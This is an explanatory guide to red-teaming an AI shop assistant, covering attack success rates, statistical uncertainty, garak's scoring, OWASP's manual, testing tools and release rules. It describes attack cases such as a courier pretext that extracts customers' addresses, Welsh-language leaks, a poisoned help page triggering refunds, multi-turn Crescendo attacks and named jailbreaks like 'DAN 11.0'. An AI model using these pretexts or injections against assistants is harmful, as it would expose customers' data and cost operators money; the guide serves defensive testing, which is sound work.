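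The model assumes that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal, which won't be true if ordinary software blocks some of them. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found many goals that never succeeded in 100 attempts and added a separate group for goals with exactly zero chance of success. The shop should do the same for refunds that the payment software can't pay.

garak now reports a related figure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* replies to a prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. If one of five replies to a prompt was a hit, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. This helps with the ambiguous scan result of 835/840 at five replies per prompt. If one prompt failed all five times, hit@5 is 1/168, or 0.6%. If five prompts failed once each, it is 5/168, or 3%. By default, garak prints hit@1 and the figure for all the replies it collected, so five replies per prompt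 give no direct measurement of what 50 attempts would do.

An attacker can also vary the attack between attempts. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, a method in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a message. They ran it with three different sets of instructions. Against Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. The average over nine combinations of instructions and conversation length was only 39.7%. They recommend reporting the best rate, the average and the combined coverage. But using three sets also meant making three attempts, and running the best set three times might have closed part of the gap between 69% and 88%.

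A tester who tries nine versions of an attack and reports the best one should also test that version on new goals, since it may have beaten the others partly by luck.

The shop needs a different success rate for each of its two threat models. For the dishonest customer who wants an address, it should report how often an attack succeeds within the number of attempts he can make in the chat before someone notices. For the ordinary customer with the opened game, who asks once and believes the answer, it should report the single-attempt rate. Even if that rate is only 2%, 10,000 such questions would produce about 200 wrong answers.

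### Sampling error

Suppose the tester makes 300 independent attempts to get an address and none succeeds. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so she would need about 3,000 attempts, all failing, to lower it to 0.1%.

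Software may hide this uncertainty. By default, garak calculates 95% confidence intervals for results with at least 30 samples by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws samples from the observed results. If no attack succeeded, every redraw also contains no successes. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, one such interval ran from 0% to 0%, while an exact calculation put the upper limit at 3.6%. Testers should use an exact method for any result with no successful attacks.

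The attempts may also be less independent than they look. If the 300 attempts are 60 messages sent five times each, and the assistant nearly always responds to a repeated message in the same way, they provide little more information than 60 attempts would. The upper limit is then closer to 5% than to 1%.

Comparing two rates takes even more data. Suppose 12 of 300 attempts succeed before a fix and 6 of 300 after it. The rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 4.7 percentage points to a deterioration of 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, the shop would need about 1,100 independent attempts each time. Fewer are often enough if it uses the same goals before and after the fix and compares the results goal by goal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the result for every request so that this kind of comparison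 is possible.

### garak's calibration and its overall score

A pass rate of 70% on a garak probe could be excellent or terrible, depending on how hard the probe is. garak's *Calibration* explains how the project compares each result with those of a reference set of models. The set should contain recent models of different sizes, with at most two from any provider. For each pair of probe and detector, garak calculates a Z-score:

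Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) / their standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the reference models' pass rates vary around their average. If that average is 50% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a target that passes 70% gets a Z-score of +2, which is far better than average, although the attack still works 30% of the time. If the reference models average 99% with a standard deviation of one point, a target at 97% gets −2 despite failing only 3% of the time. garak sets a minimum standard deviation so that the formula doesn't divide by zero when all the reference models do equally well.

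The project prefers models with openly available weights for its reference set because they are easier to test, so a good Z-score doesn't show that the shop's assistant would beat the best commercial models. The score can also drop when the project updates the set, even if the assistant's pass rate hasn't changed.

garak can also reduce a whole scan to one number between 1.0 and 5.0, the tier-based score, where higher is better. It grades both the pass rate and the Z-score of each pair from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and keeps the lower grade. It then groups the pairs by the importance of their probes, with the most important in Tier 1, and leaves out everything below Tier 2. For each tier, it takes the harmonic mean, which pulls the result towards the low grades. Tier 1 counts twice as much as Tier 2.

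Suppose the shop's assistant gets grades of 4, 2 and 4 in Tier 1, and 5 and 5 in Tier 2:

Tier 1: 3 / (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 3.0

Tier 2: 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5.0

Overall: (2 × 3.0 + 5.0) / 3 = 3.7

An ordinary average would have given Tier 1 a 3.3. If the grade of 2 fell to 1, Tier 1 would drop to 2.0 and the overall score to 3.0, so a serious weakness does lower the score. But three Tier 1 grades of 3 would also give an overall score of 3.7. The shop couldn't tell from the score alone whether its assistant was mediocre at everything or had one weakness that needed fixing immediately.

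garak's documentation is blunt about this. It calls relying on the score instead of the full results a security risk "without exceptions", and advises users not to let other people do it either. The score also tends to get worse with newer versions of garak, even if the target and the configuration stay the same. garak prints a checksum, a short code, with each score, and two scores with different checksums are definitely not comparable.

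### What a report has to state

Nguyen and colleagues give a long list of the information another researcher would need in order to check a success rate. This shorter version draws on their list and on Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations. The entries come from an invented test of refunds in the shop.

| What to state | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The payment record shows more than $20 refunded on one order. A promise in the chat doesn't count |
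| Goals and their origin | 60 refund stories that two colleagues based on last year's complaints; full list attached |
| Target | Test copy of the complete assistant, with the model version, system prompt, temperature and guardrails |
| Attack and access | Crescendo without backtracking, from an ordinary customer account; versions of PyRIT and the attacker model attached |
| Attempts and stopping rule | Up to ten conversations per goal, ending at the first success |
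| Result, with its unit | 9 of 60 goals (15%) within ten conversations; 2 of 60 (3%) in the first conversation |
| Matched control | The plain request, also up to ten conversations: 3 of 60 goals (5%) |
| Scorer and its errors | A script that reads the payment records; a colleague checked 50 of its verdicts and found no errors |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the 15%: about 8% to 26% |
| Unusable runs | Four conversations ended in connection errors, and the tester repeated them |

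The report should state the unit, which is easy to leave out and can greatly change the figure. Here, "a success rate of 3%" and "a success rate of 15%" would both be true. The report should also say how it averages across categories, because a category with 40 goals will outweigh one with five unless each category counts equally. NIST suggests giving results for individual tasks as well as the total.

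Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting calls to the target, the attacker model and the scorer separately, because attacks with the same number of attempts can take different amounts of effort.

Some findings, such as a leaked address, don't need a success rate, and the report can just describe how the attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming that only aims to find such examples.

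When the shop publishes an attack success rate, it should keep a log of every message and reply in order, including failed attempts. Another tester can then work out how many goals the attacks achieved within one, five or ten conversations, and compare her own result with the figure for the same number of conversations.

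## Combining the layers in one test programme

In the shop's invented scan, only the messages in Welsh got other customers' addresses. The scan doesn't show whether a longer conversation in Welsh would get more of them, or whether Welsh text on a help page could trigger a refund. But the tester knows both are worth trying, and can run the multi-turn address tests in Welsh before spending money on other languages.

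### How one layer supplies the next

Testers can also turn attacks found by hand into automated tests. Suppose a colleague tells the assistant she is a courier standing in the rain with a parcel, and it gives her the customer's address. The tester separates the technique (posing as a courier) from the intent (getting an address), writes 30 versions of the story and runs each five times. The tester can then try the same technique with other intents, such as cancelling an order.

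Gray Swan does this on a large scale with its public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers filtered these with a stricter judge model and kept up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, which left 4,700 attacks. They could then use this set to test models that weren't in the contest.

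A stored attack may fail when it is run again, though. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful attacks from a later contest, and many failed even on the model where they had first succeeded. The shop should therefore rerun a successful attack several times before storing it, and record how often it works.

How well attacks transfer also depends on the model they come from. In that set, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop moves to a stronger model, its old attacks may all fail without revealing much about the new model's weaknesses.

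Once the tester confirms a failure, she keeps it as a regression test, together with the scorer, the order's starting state and the success rate before the fix. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's red-teaming manual, says the manual's draft also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in the live system. For the courier, that could be an alert whenever a reply contains an address that doesn't belong to the logged-in account.

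### Starting with a scan or with people

Red Hat, which sells automated testing, argues that most organisations either skip adversarial testing or rely on improvised manual work that can't keep up with development. It says a single command can start its automated tests. Scans also find simple failures, such as an assistant that recites its system prompt to anyone who asks, so people don't have to look for them by hand.

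In Indicator's guide, testers first explore by hand, group the failures they find by type, and only then run an optimised attack. The automated stage then concentrates on failures they have already seen in this product.

A scan that uses stored attacks may also find little on a strong model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful intents. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. The deeper tests are therefore still worth running when a scan of such a model finds nothing.

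The shop can do both, because the scan mostly takes computer time. The scan can run over the weekend, and two colleagues can explore on Monday before seeing the results, so that its categories don't influence what they try. The order matters more for tests that take more work. Building 20 agent scenarios before knowing where the assistant tends to fail would waste effort. Direct calls to the payment and order software should come before everything else, because they take minutes and can expose the worst failures.

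### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, published on October 20, 2026, divides the work by project stage. This table's descriptions follow NeuralTrust's account of the July draft, and the shop examples are invented.

| Phase | What the team does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets objectives, picks people with the right skills, agrees on rules | Nobody may touch a live order |
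| Reconnaissance | Studies the system's design, behaviour and defences | The tester guesses the underlying model from the way it refuses |
| Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system | She discovers that suppliers upload their own product descriptions |
| Exploitation | Attacks | She poses as the courier |
| Persistence | Checks whether a compromise outlasts the chat or opens up restricted actions | She returns on Friday to see whether Monday's false VIP status still works |
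| Impact assessment | Works out what the attack exposed and how serious it is | She counts the orders whose addresses a stranger could get |
| Reporting | Scores the results reproducibly and explains them to managers, engineers and compliance staff | She gives the success rate per attempt and per goal |
| Remediation | Turns successful attacks into regression tests and monitoring rules | The courier joins the regression tests |

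All four layers supply attacks for exploitation, and agent tests also cover persistence and impact assessment. A scan can help with reconnaissance too, because its log contains many refusals.

Each scheme fills a gap in the other. A team that thinks only in layers may start attacking before anyone has looked at the suppliers' descriptions, while phases alone don't settle how to divide exploitation time between single messages and agents. The checklists in OWASP's earlier guide, OWASP (2025), were closer to the layered order, starting with the model and moving on to its implementation. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly goes from individual prompts to the entire system.

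### People and programs as attackers

The most quoted figures in favour of automation come from Crucible, a free website where players try, for example, to get a secret string out of a chatbot. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they automated at least some of the work, compared with 47.6% of cases where they worked entirely by hand.

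The users chose their own methods, so this wasn't an experiment. Somebody who gave up after three messages counts as a manual failure, while few people write a script for a challenge they don't care about. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers also used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated, so a short script that worked at once could easily have been classed as manual.

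The automators' higher solve rate does not appear to come from choosing easier challenges. Applying the manual solve rate for each challenge to the mix that the automators tried gives about 48%, almost exactly the overall manual rate. But the automators may have been more persistent or more skilled, and the data can't separate those explanations from the effect of automation.

Mulla and colleagues recommend using people for ideas and programs for systematic variation, but their own figures don't clearly support this. Of the 347 cases with any automation, the 187 that also included manual sessions had a lower solve rate (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%). Perhaps people combined the two mainly when they were stuck.

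In another comparison, human attackers did better than an automated search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a selected set of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Those attackers were participants in an online contest with more than 500 entrants, so the result shows that a large group can outperform an automated search, but not that a small team would.

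Attackers' skill also varies widely. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few strong participants disproportionately influenced the results. They identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and four of these each came from a single person. The success rates in such a contest therefore combine the results of experts and beginners. They also reflect conditions that favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, which a real attacker usually can't.

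Good testers can come from unexpected backgrounds. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The shop's best manual tester may well be the person who answers complaints. However, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical preparation than fooling a chatbot.

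Programs keep getting better at red teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 70 challenges in which the best models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult tasks. Current models presumably solve more.

The lessons Microsoft's red team drew from 100 products come from experience rather than a controlled comparison. The team turned to PyRIT because manual testing couldn't keep up with the number of products, but it still relies on people for judgments that require subject expertise, cultural knowledge, or a sense of how a distressed user might take a reply. That division seems sensible for the shop too. A person would come up with the courier test, a program would run it 150 times, and a person would read the replies.

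### A budget for the shop

This invented budget covers one full round of tests before a release. It assumes that each run of an agent scenario takes eight calls to the assistant, that a judge model grades the framework-specific tests, and that simple programs grade the scan and the agent tests.

| Layer | Plan | Calls to the assistant | Calls to attacker and judge models | Tester's days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
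| Baseline scan | 2,000 prompts, five times each | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Framework-specific tests | 400 tests, three times each | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Multi-turn tests | 50 goals, five times each, up to 30 model calls per conversation | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Agent tests | 20 scenarios, ten times each (200 episodes) | 1,600 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 15,300 | 6,200 | 12.5 |

The scan accounts for about two thirds of the calls to the assistant. The agent tests take about two thirds of the tester's time, since someone has to build the test copy and write the scripts that check the payment records. If a call costs one cent and a tester's day costs $400, the calls cost $215 and the tester's time costs $5,000, so reducing the number of prompts would save very little. The table doesn't include exploration by hand, which would add $800 if two colleagues each spent a day on it.

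The programme's weak point is that it runs each agent scenario only ten times. A failure that occurs in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which studies AI penetration testers, recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Even 30 runs will reliably reveal only large differences in rates, such as 50% versus about 86%.

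Once a scenario exists, running it more times is cheap. Going from 10 runs to 60 would add 8,000 calls, or $80, and reduce the chance of missing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs to about 5%. The shop could cover half of that cost by running the scan prompts three times each instead of five. The results of Gray Swan's 2025 contest are another reason to favour the agent tests. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, although the participants chose which scenarios to attack.

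### What to run, and when

The shop can't spend 12 days on testing every time somebody corrects a help page.

| Occasion | Tests |
|---|---|
| Every change to the prompt, help pages, tools or surrounding software | Regression tests, direct calls to the tools, a short scan and some harmless requests |
| A new model, a new tool or a major release | The full budget, plus exploration by hand |
| Every few months, even if nothing has changed | New attacks, an updated scan and a day of exploration |

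The tests that run on every change should finish within about an hour, or people will start skipping them. Running sixty regression tests five times each takes only 300 conversations, many of them a single message long.

Periodic tests are needed because attackers learn, even if the assistant stays the same. SecurityWeek reported that the disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 appeared shortly after launch, despite extensive internal and external red teaming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round.

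One Anthropic system card divides testing in a similar way. Its contents list has separate sections for single harmful requests, single harmless requests, multi-turn conversations, malicious use of agents, and prompt injection. The prompt-injection section includes external red teaming, adaptive attackers, and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

The layers need separate tests because testing one can miss a decline in another. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

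Anthropic also tests the model alone and in its own chat product, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. The earlier card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that replies about suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the chat product's system prompt while it worked on training future models. A shop that builds its assistant directly on the model writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't get that fix automatically.

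### Deciding whether to release

The assistant's replies vary from run to run, so the shop needs a rule for how many failures it will accept, and that number should depend on the harm a failure could cause.

| Failure | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Another customer's address | No leak in 300 attempts, and the order software rejects every direct request for someone else's data |
| A refund above the limit | None paid, and the payment software rejects direct requests |
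| An invented return rule | At most 2 in 100 answers to ordinary questions |
| A rude joke | At most 10 in 100 replies to provocation |

A clear limit can still lead to the wrong decision. If the assistant invents a rule in 1% of all its answers, it will meet the third condition 92% of the time, so the shop will occasionally hold back an acceptable version. If the true rate is 5%, an unacceptable version will still pass 12% of the time. With 500 questions and a limit of 12 failures, both mistakes become rare.

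Developers under pressure may be tempted to rerun a failed test until it passes. With 100 questions per run, a version that invents rules 5% of the time has a 47% chance of passing at least once in five runs. The regression tests, by contrast, can raise too many false alarms. If each of 60 tests fails by chance 1% of the time, at least one will fail in 45% of rounds, and people will soon ignore the failures. The shop can avoid both problems by setting a rule in advance that any failure leads to 50 more runs of that test and that the decision counts all the runs, including the first.

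A failure's frequency in the tests also differs from its frequency in the shop. The assistant may tell a rude joke in 10% of provocations, but if one customer in 5,000 provokes it, a shop with 10,000 chats a month will see such a joke about once every five months. The poisoned kettle tip led to an unearned refund in 3% of chats. If 400 customers a month ask about kettles, the shop loses about $240 a month, which is bearable for a month. One leaked address could put somebody in danger, so the first condition includes a control that doesn't depend on how the model replies.

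Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* suggests that developers set these limits with brand or public-relations specialists, who can better judge which replies would damage a company's reputation.

### Retesting a fix

Suppose the original courier message got an address in 12 of 50 attempts. The developers add a sentence to the system prompt saying that couriers never need addresses from the assistant, and the same message now fails all 50 times. The tester then tries messages from a florist, a worried neighbour and a man who has found a wallet. These get an address in 9 of 50 attempts, which suggests that the added sentence fixed the courier case without stopping the assistant from giving out addresses in response to other stories.

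Published defences have failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers bypassed all 12 defences they studied, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

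The tester can guard against this by writing 30 variants of each confirmed attack and showing the developers only 15. If the fix works on those but not on the other 15, it is too narrow. Once the developers have studied the failures, the hidden variants no longer work as a hidden test, so she has to write new ones for the next attempt. The old ones stay in the regression tests, where they can still reveal that a later change has undone the fix.

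She should also tell the attackers about the fix. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of any defence, and the same details can go in an attacker model's instructions. A model told that the assistant treats couriers as suspect will probably try someone other than a courier.

The shop's developers eventually change the order software so that it releases only the addresses on the logged-in account. The tester repeats all 30 variants. She also sends a direct request for another customer's order, and the software rejects it. Finally, she checks that customers can still see their own addresses.

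## Why teams use several tools instead of one standard

The shop now uses several tools for its tests. garak runs the weekend scan, Promptfoo writes tests for the shop's own rules, PyRIT runs the long conversations about swimsuits, and homemade scripts read the payment records. The owner might reasonably ask why one program can't do all this and produce a score she can compare with other shops' scores.

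### The CSET survey

CSET's survey of red-teaming tools helps explain why teams use several. It covers 23 resources, of which 18 are evaluation tools that can run tests against a target. The other five only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. The survey appeared between August 2025, the date of the GPT-5 system card it cites, and April 2026, when CSET published a later guide.

Yee (2025) kept a catalogue while working as a research assistant at CSET. It seems to be the basis of the survey, although it has 24 entries. By its labels, only 10 of the 18 evaluation tools are specifically for red teaming. Some of the others explain how a model arrived at a prediction or look for bias in its predictions, so they don't compete with garak.

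CSET places the evaluation tools on a range from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. A benchmark-style tool is convenient because it comes with its own prompts and a ready-made way to run them, but somebody has to keep adding new attacks, and many of the tools had no active developer to do so. A harness such as Inspect can connect to many kinds of AI system, but the team has to supply the test data and write code for anything unusual. A team without programmers may therefore end up with the developers' defaults even when it uses a harness.

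About half of the 18 evaluation tools had AI-powered scorers. Yee's catalogue lists 10, but one of these is AgentDojo, whose standard tests use fixed programs to check the result. CSET worries that teams have little basis for trusting AI-powered scorers. Teams can check a human tester's education, experience and reputation, but a language model may know a great deal about a subject and still grade replies about it badly.

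The interface determines who can take part. Graphical interfaces suit people who don't program, but they are awkward for large tests. Command-line tools run large tests quickly, but their output becomes hard to read after a few dozen exchanges. Python libraries let teams that can code build whatever they need. In Yee's catalogue, 17 of the 18 evaluation tools are available as Python libraries, and only five have a graphical or web interface. If a team's best manual tester is a colleague who answers complaints and doesn't program, someone else will probably have to set up a tool for her.

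The tools also differ in what they report. A full log lets the team check every verdict, but few people will read 10,000 exchanges. A success rate is easy to compare but hides the differences between replies, which is risky if the scorer makes many mistakes. Some tools give both, such as Promptfoo, which shows graphs of success rates and a table of the conversations.

### The threat model inside each tool

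CSET's central argument is that every tool has a built-in threat model. Its developers decide which systems it can reach, which inputs it sends, how much of the work it automates and what it records. Those decisions focus testing on certain attackers and harms, even if nobody wrote them down as a threat model.

CSET returns to its example of the company assistant that can send email. If a tool tests only whether prompt injection can make the assistant leak files, a good result doesn't show whether it might destroy the company's digital infrastructure on its own while working for an innocent user.

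The shop's tools differ in the same way. Most of garak's probes imitate a user who deliberately types strange messages. AgentDojo simulates an honest user and an attacker who can write in the emails or documents the agent reads. Neither covers the customer who politely asks about returning an opened game and gets an invented rule. Promptfoo can test for that, but only if the shop's description includes the real rule.

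*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* showed that four scanners could report very different success rates for the same model. *AVISE* (2026), which presents another system for testing AI security, describes existing tools as suitable within their own scope but warns that they may not work as expected outside the laboratory unless their developers designed them for real conditions.

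CSET's argument convincingly describes what tools do by default, but it is based on inspecting the tools, not on an experiment in which teams with different tools attacked the same product. It also applies less to tools that users can easily change. The shop's tester can give PyRIT a new goal in one sentence, but she would need much longer to adapt an injection benchmark to test for bad advice about opened games.

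CSET concludes that no tool is right for every case and lists questions for choosing one. Can the tool reach the system? Can the testers operate it? Does it send private data to an outside service? Does it save enough information to repeat the test? Will anyone still maintain it next year? The shop can't rely on a single tool because of the first question, since no tool can read its payment records until somebody connects the two.

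### The main open-source tools in late 2026

This table shows what each tool can do with little extra work. Most release dates come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison dated November 9. The entries for garak and PyRIT are newer.

| Tool | Main target | Attacks | Usual scorer | Suits | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Complete applications | Tests written from a description, as single messages or conversations | Judge model | Developers who test after every change | 0.125.1, October 2026 |
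| garak | Models and applications | Mostly ready-made prompts, some adaptive attacks | String matching, classifiers, some judge models | Testers who want a broad scan at once | 0.18, current in early December 2026 |
| PyRIT | Models and applications | Converters and multi-turn attacks | Often a judge model | Security teams that write Python | 1.2.1, current in early December 2026 |
| Inspect | Models and agents | Whatever the user supplies | A program or judge model of the user's choice | Evaluators who write their own tests | 0.3.288, November 2026 |
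| AI-Infra-Guard | Agents and the software around them | Attacks on agents, plus scans for known software flaws | For the scans, a list of known flaws | Teams that run their own AI infrastructure | 4.6.9, November 2026 |
| Giskard | Models and applications | Ready-made and generated tests | Judge model | Python developers | 1.0.6 of its agents package, October 2026 |
| DeepTeam | Models and agents | Generated attacks | Judge model | Python developers | 1.0.9, November 2025 |
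| AgentDojo | Agents in simulated workplaces | Injections in outside content | Fixed programs | Researchers who compare defences | 0.1.35, October 2025 |

AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, looks for known flaws in the servers and add-ons that give an agent its tools. The other testing tools mostly leave these out. But its web interface has no login, so putting it on the public internet could create a new weakness, and the project warns users against doing so.

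Release dates are only a rough guide to maintenance. DeepTeam and AgentDojo have gone more than a year without a numbered release, but their developers were still changing the code in October and June 2026, respectively. Two smaller tools from Yee's catalogue look less actively maintained. As of November 9, FuzzyAI had not changed for nine months and promptmap had not changed for eleven months.

An outdated scanner is a bigger problem than an outdated harness, because the scanner keeps sending last year's jailbreaks while the harness runs whatever the team gives it. The comparison of tools also aged quickly, since newer versions of both garak and PyRIT came out within a month.

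### garak for breadth, PyRIT for depth

The usual advice is to use garak for broad scans and PyRIT for long, custom attacks. Agent Security Index gives similar advice. This is still reasonable for someone choosing a first tool, but the two tools now overlap a good deal.

NVIDIA's list of garak probes includes GOAT and TAP, which both adapt to the target, and "fitd" (foot in the door), which starts with a small request and builds up to larger ones. Another probe, "agent_breaker", is for testing agents. A team that already uses garak can therefore try some multi-turn attacks without installing PyRIT.

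PyRIT has moved in the other direction. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes a ready-made test modelled on garak's encoding probe. The test runs with a single command, offers 17 encodings, and by default uses the same texts as garak, which are slurs and pieces of web code. The results include a baseline to compare with the encoded versions. In a sample run against GPT-4o, the baseline succeeded in its only attempt and the base64 versions succeeded in 90% of 20 attempts. That run used one text and an early version of PyRIT, so it is very weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it shows that PyRIT can run a simple scan.

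Garak and PyRIT still differ in how much the tester has to decide. With garak, she can name a target, start the scan and accept the goals and detectors that come with the probes. PyRIT's main attacks need a goal, an attacker model and usually a scorer. This extra setup is a nuisance for a first scan but an advantage in the swimsuit example, where the tester has to write the goal and grading instructions anyway because no ready-made probe contains the shop's return policy.

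If the shop has already connected PyRIT to its assistant, it could use PyRIT's encoding test and skip that part of the garak scan. Running both and counting them as separate tests would be wasteful. But PyRIT's few standard scenarios don't replace the full garak scan, which has more than 190 probes.

### What it costs to combine tools

Walton (2026), who tests clients' applications for the security company TrustedSec, describes in *LLMHaxor Update* the work of connecting testing tools to those applications. A year earlier, testers had to write an adapter to connect PyRIT or a similar tool to a client's application. By September 2026, newer tools often needed only small adjustments to the request format, and testers could have a language model write the connection. Walton had expected LLMHaxor, a small tool he wrote, to become obsolete, but he kept running into the same problems to a lesser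 degree.

Many of these problems have little to do with AI. The tool has to log in, stay logged in and detect when its access has expired. It also has to format each message correctly, or the tester may test a different layer from the one she intended. A scorer could then misclassify error messages as refusals, as with an assistant that crashes during a scan.

Clients' applications also change. Many chat applications now stream their replies over WebSockets, connections that stay open so text can arrive piece by piece. Walton's tool couldn't test these until he added a component that collects the pieces and passes them on in the older format.

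The choice of tool also depends on where it can run. Most tools need a lot of other software, so testers usually install them in a virtual machine or container and copy it for each job. They can't do this if a client insists that all testing take place on its own computer, with no internet connection and no permission to install anything. Walton's tool handles this case by using a small language model that runs on the computer's ordinary processor. He is describing his own tool, so he emphasizes situations that suit it, but they sound fairly common. A small model may be a weak attacker, so the client's restrictions could also reduce what testers find.

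Another drawback of using several tools is duplicate findings. *Augustus* (2026), the documentation for a scanner from the security company Praetorian, lists more than 210 attacks. Many have the same names as garak's probes, including the late grandmother and a jailbreak called "DAN 11.0". One of its multi-turn strategies is inspired by Promptfoo. If garak and Augustus both report that the grandmother attack works on the shop's assistant, they have probably found the same weakness.

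The tester can group findings by the change that would fix them. If three tools report 14 problems, and nine are different ways to make the assistant recite its system prompt, the developers have six things to fix instead of 14. She should also be careful about treating agreement between tools as confirmation, because two scanners that send the same stored message and search for the same phrase in the reply can easily make the same mistake.

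Scores don't combine well either. If 10 of 100 replies are bad, garak may print 90/100, while PyRIT would report an attack success rate of 10%. Augustus prints a score for each probe, such as 0.85, and the label "VULN" or "SAFE". The first two figures are easy to convert, but they would still come from different tests. Averaging results across tools would give a number with no clear meaning. It is better to keep a separate history for each tool and use one scorer for the few failures that determine whether a system is released.

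**Upkeep** continues after the first round. Suppose each of three tools takes a day to connect and half a day every three months to maintain. That comes to nine days in the first year, or $3,600 at the shop's $400 a day. The shop could instead build one connection for all three tools that logs in, forwards a message, and returns the reply with the payment record. If that took two days to build and half a day every three months to maintain, the first-year total would fall to four days. A change to the login page would also require one repair instead of three.

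The shop can drop a tool that has found nothing new in several rounds. It should first check that the tool's attacks were reaching the assistant.

### Who owns the tools

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform companies use to create and run AI agents. By November, Promptfoo was part of OpenAI. The purchase affects many testers. Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were using it each month.

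Promptfoo's users test models from both OpenAI, its owner, and OpenAI's competitors. Even without rigging any tests, OpenAI can influence which attacks the developers work on first, which models they support best and how the judge model's instructions treat a borderline reply. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting many providers and models, but neither announcement gives outsiders a formal say in the tests.

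The open-source licence protects users better than the promise does, because anyone can read the code, or copy it and continue the work if they dislike the owner's decisions. But the licence doesn't cover the attacks that Promptfoo generates on its own servers by default. A company whose assistant runs on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may now be sending OpenAI a detailed description of that assistant, unless it has switched the default off.

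The free version also has a limit of 10,000 probes a month. If every call to the assistant counts as a probe, the shop's 1,200 calls for rule tests fit within that limit, but moving the 10,000-call baseline scan to Promptfoo as well would exceed it.

Like Promptfoo, several other tools belong to companies with an interest in the results. NVIDIA owns garak, Microsoft owns PyRIT and Tencent owns AI-Infra-Guard, and all three companies also develop AI models. Inspect comes from a government institute and AgentDojo from a university, ETH Zurich, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be maintained. A large owner may help with maintenance, since somebody has to pay for adding new attacks.

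AI security tools are changing owners. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) records acquisitions for 4 of the 14 tools in its red-teaming category and lists 9 as at least partly open source. On November 3, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, which makes a commercial red-teaming platform. The directory now lists LLM Guard, an open-source guardrail, as archived and unmaintained after another company bought its maker, Protect AI. The sale may not have been the reason, but users had to find a replacement.

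The shop can limit its dependence on Promptfoo by storing its own tests as plain text, with the goal, the messages and the rule for success. It can then keep using the kettle test if it has to switch to another tool. When choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's, it would be sensible to have a colleague grade a sample of both models' replies without knowing which model wrote which.

### What a standard would help with

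A common standard would make buying much easier. If three suppliers offer a shop an assistant, each can currently quote an attack success rate based on its own attacks, scorer and number of attempts. A common test would use the same ones for all three, so the shop could compare the results. Agreed requirements would also help auditors, because without them a company can run a few easy tests, pass them all and truthfully say that it has red-teamed its product.

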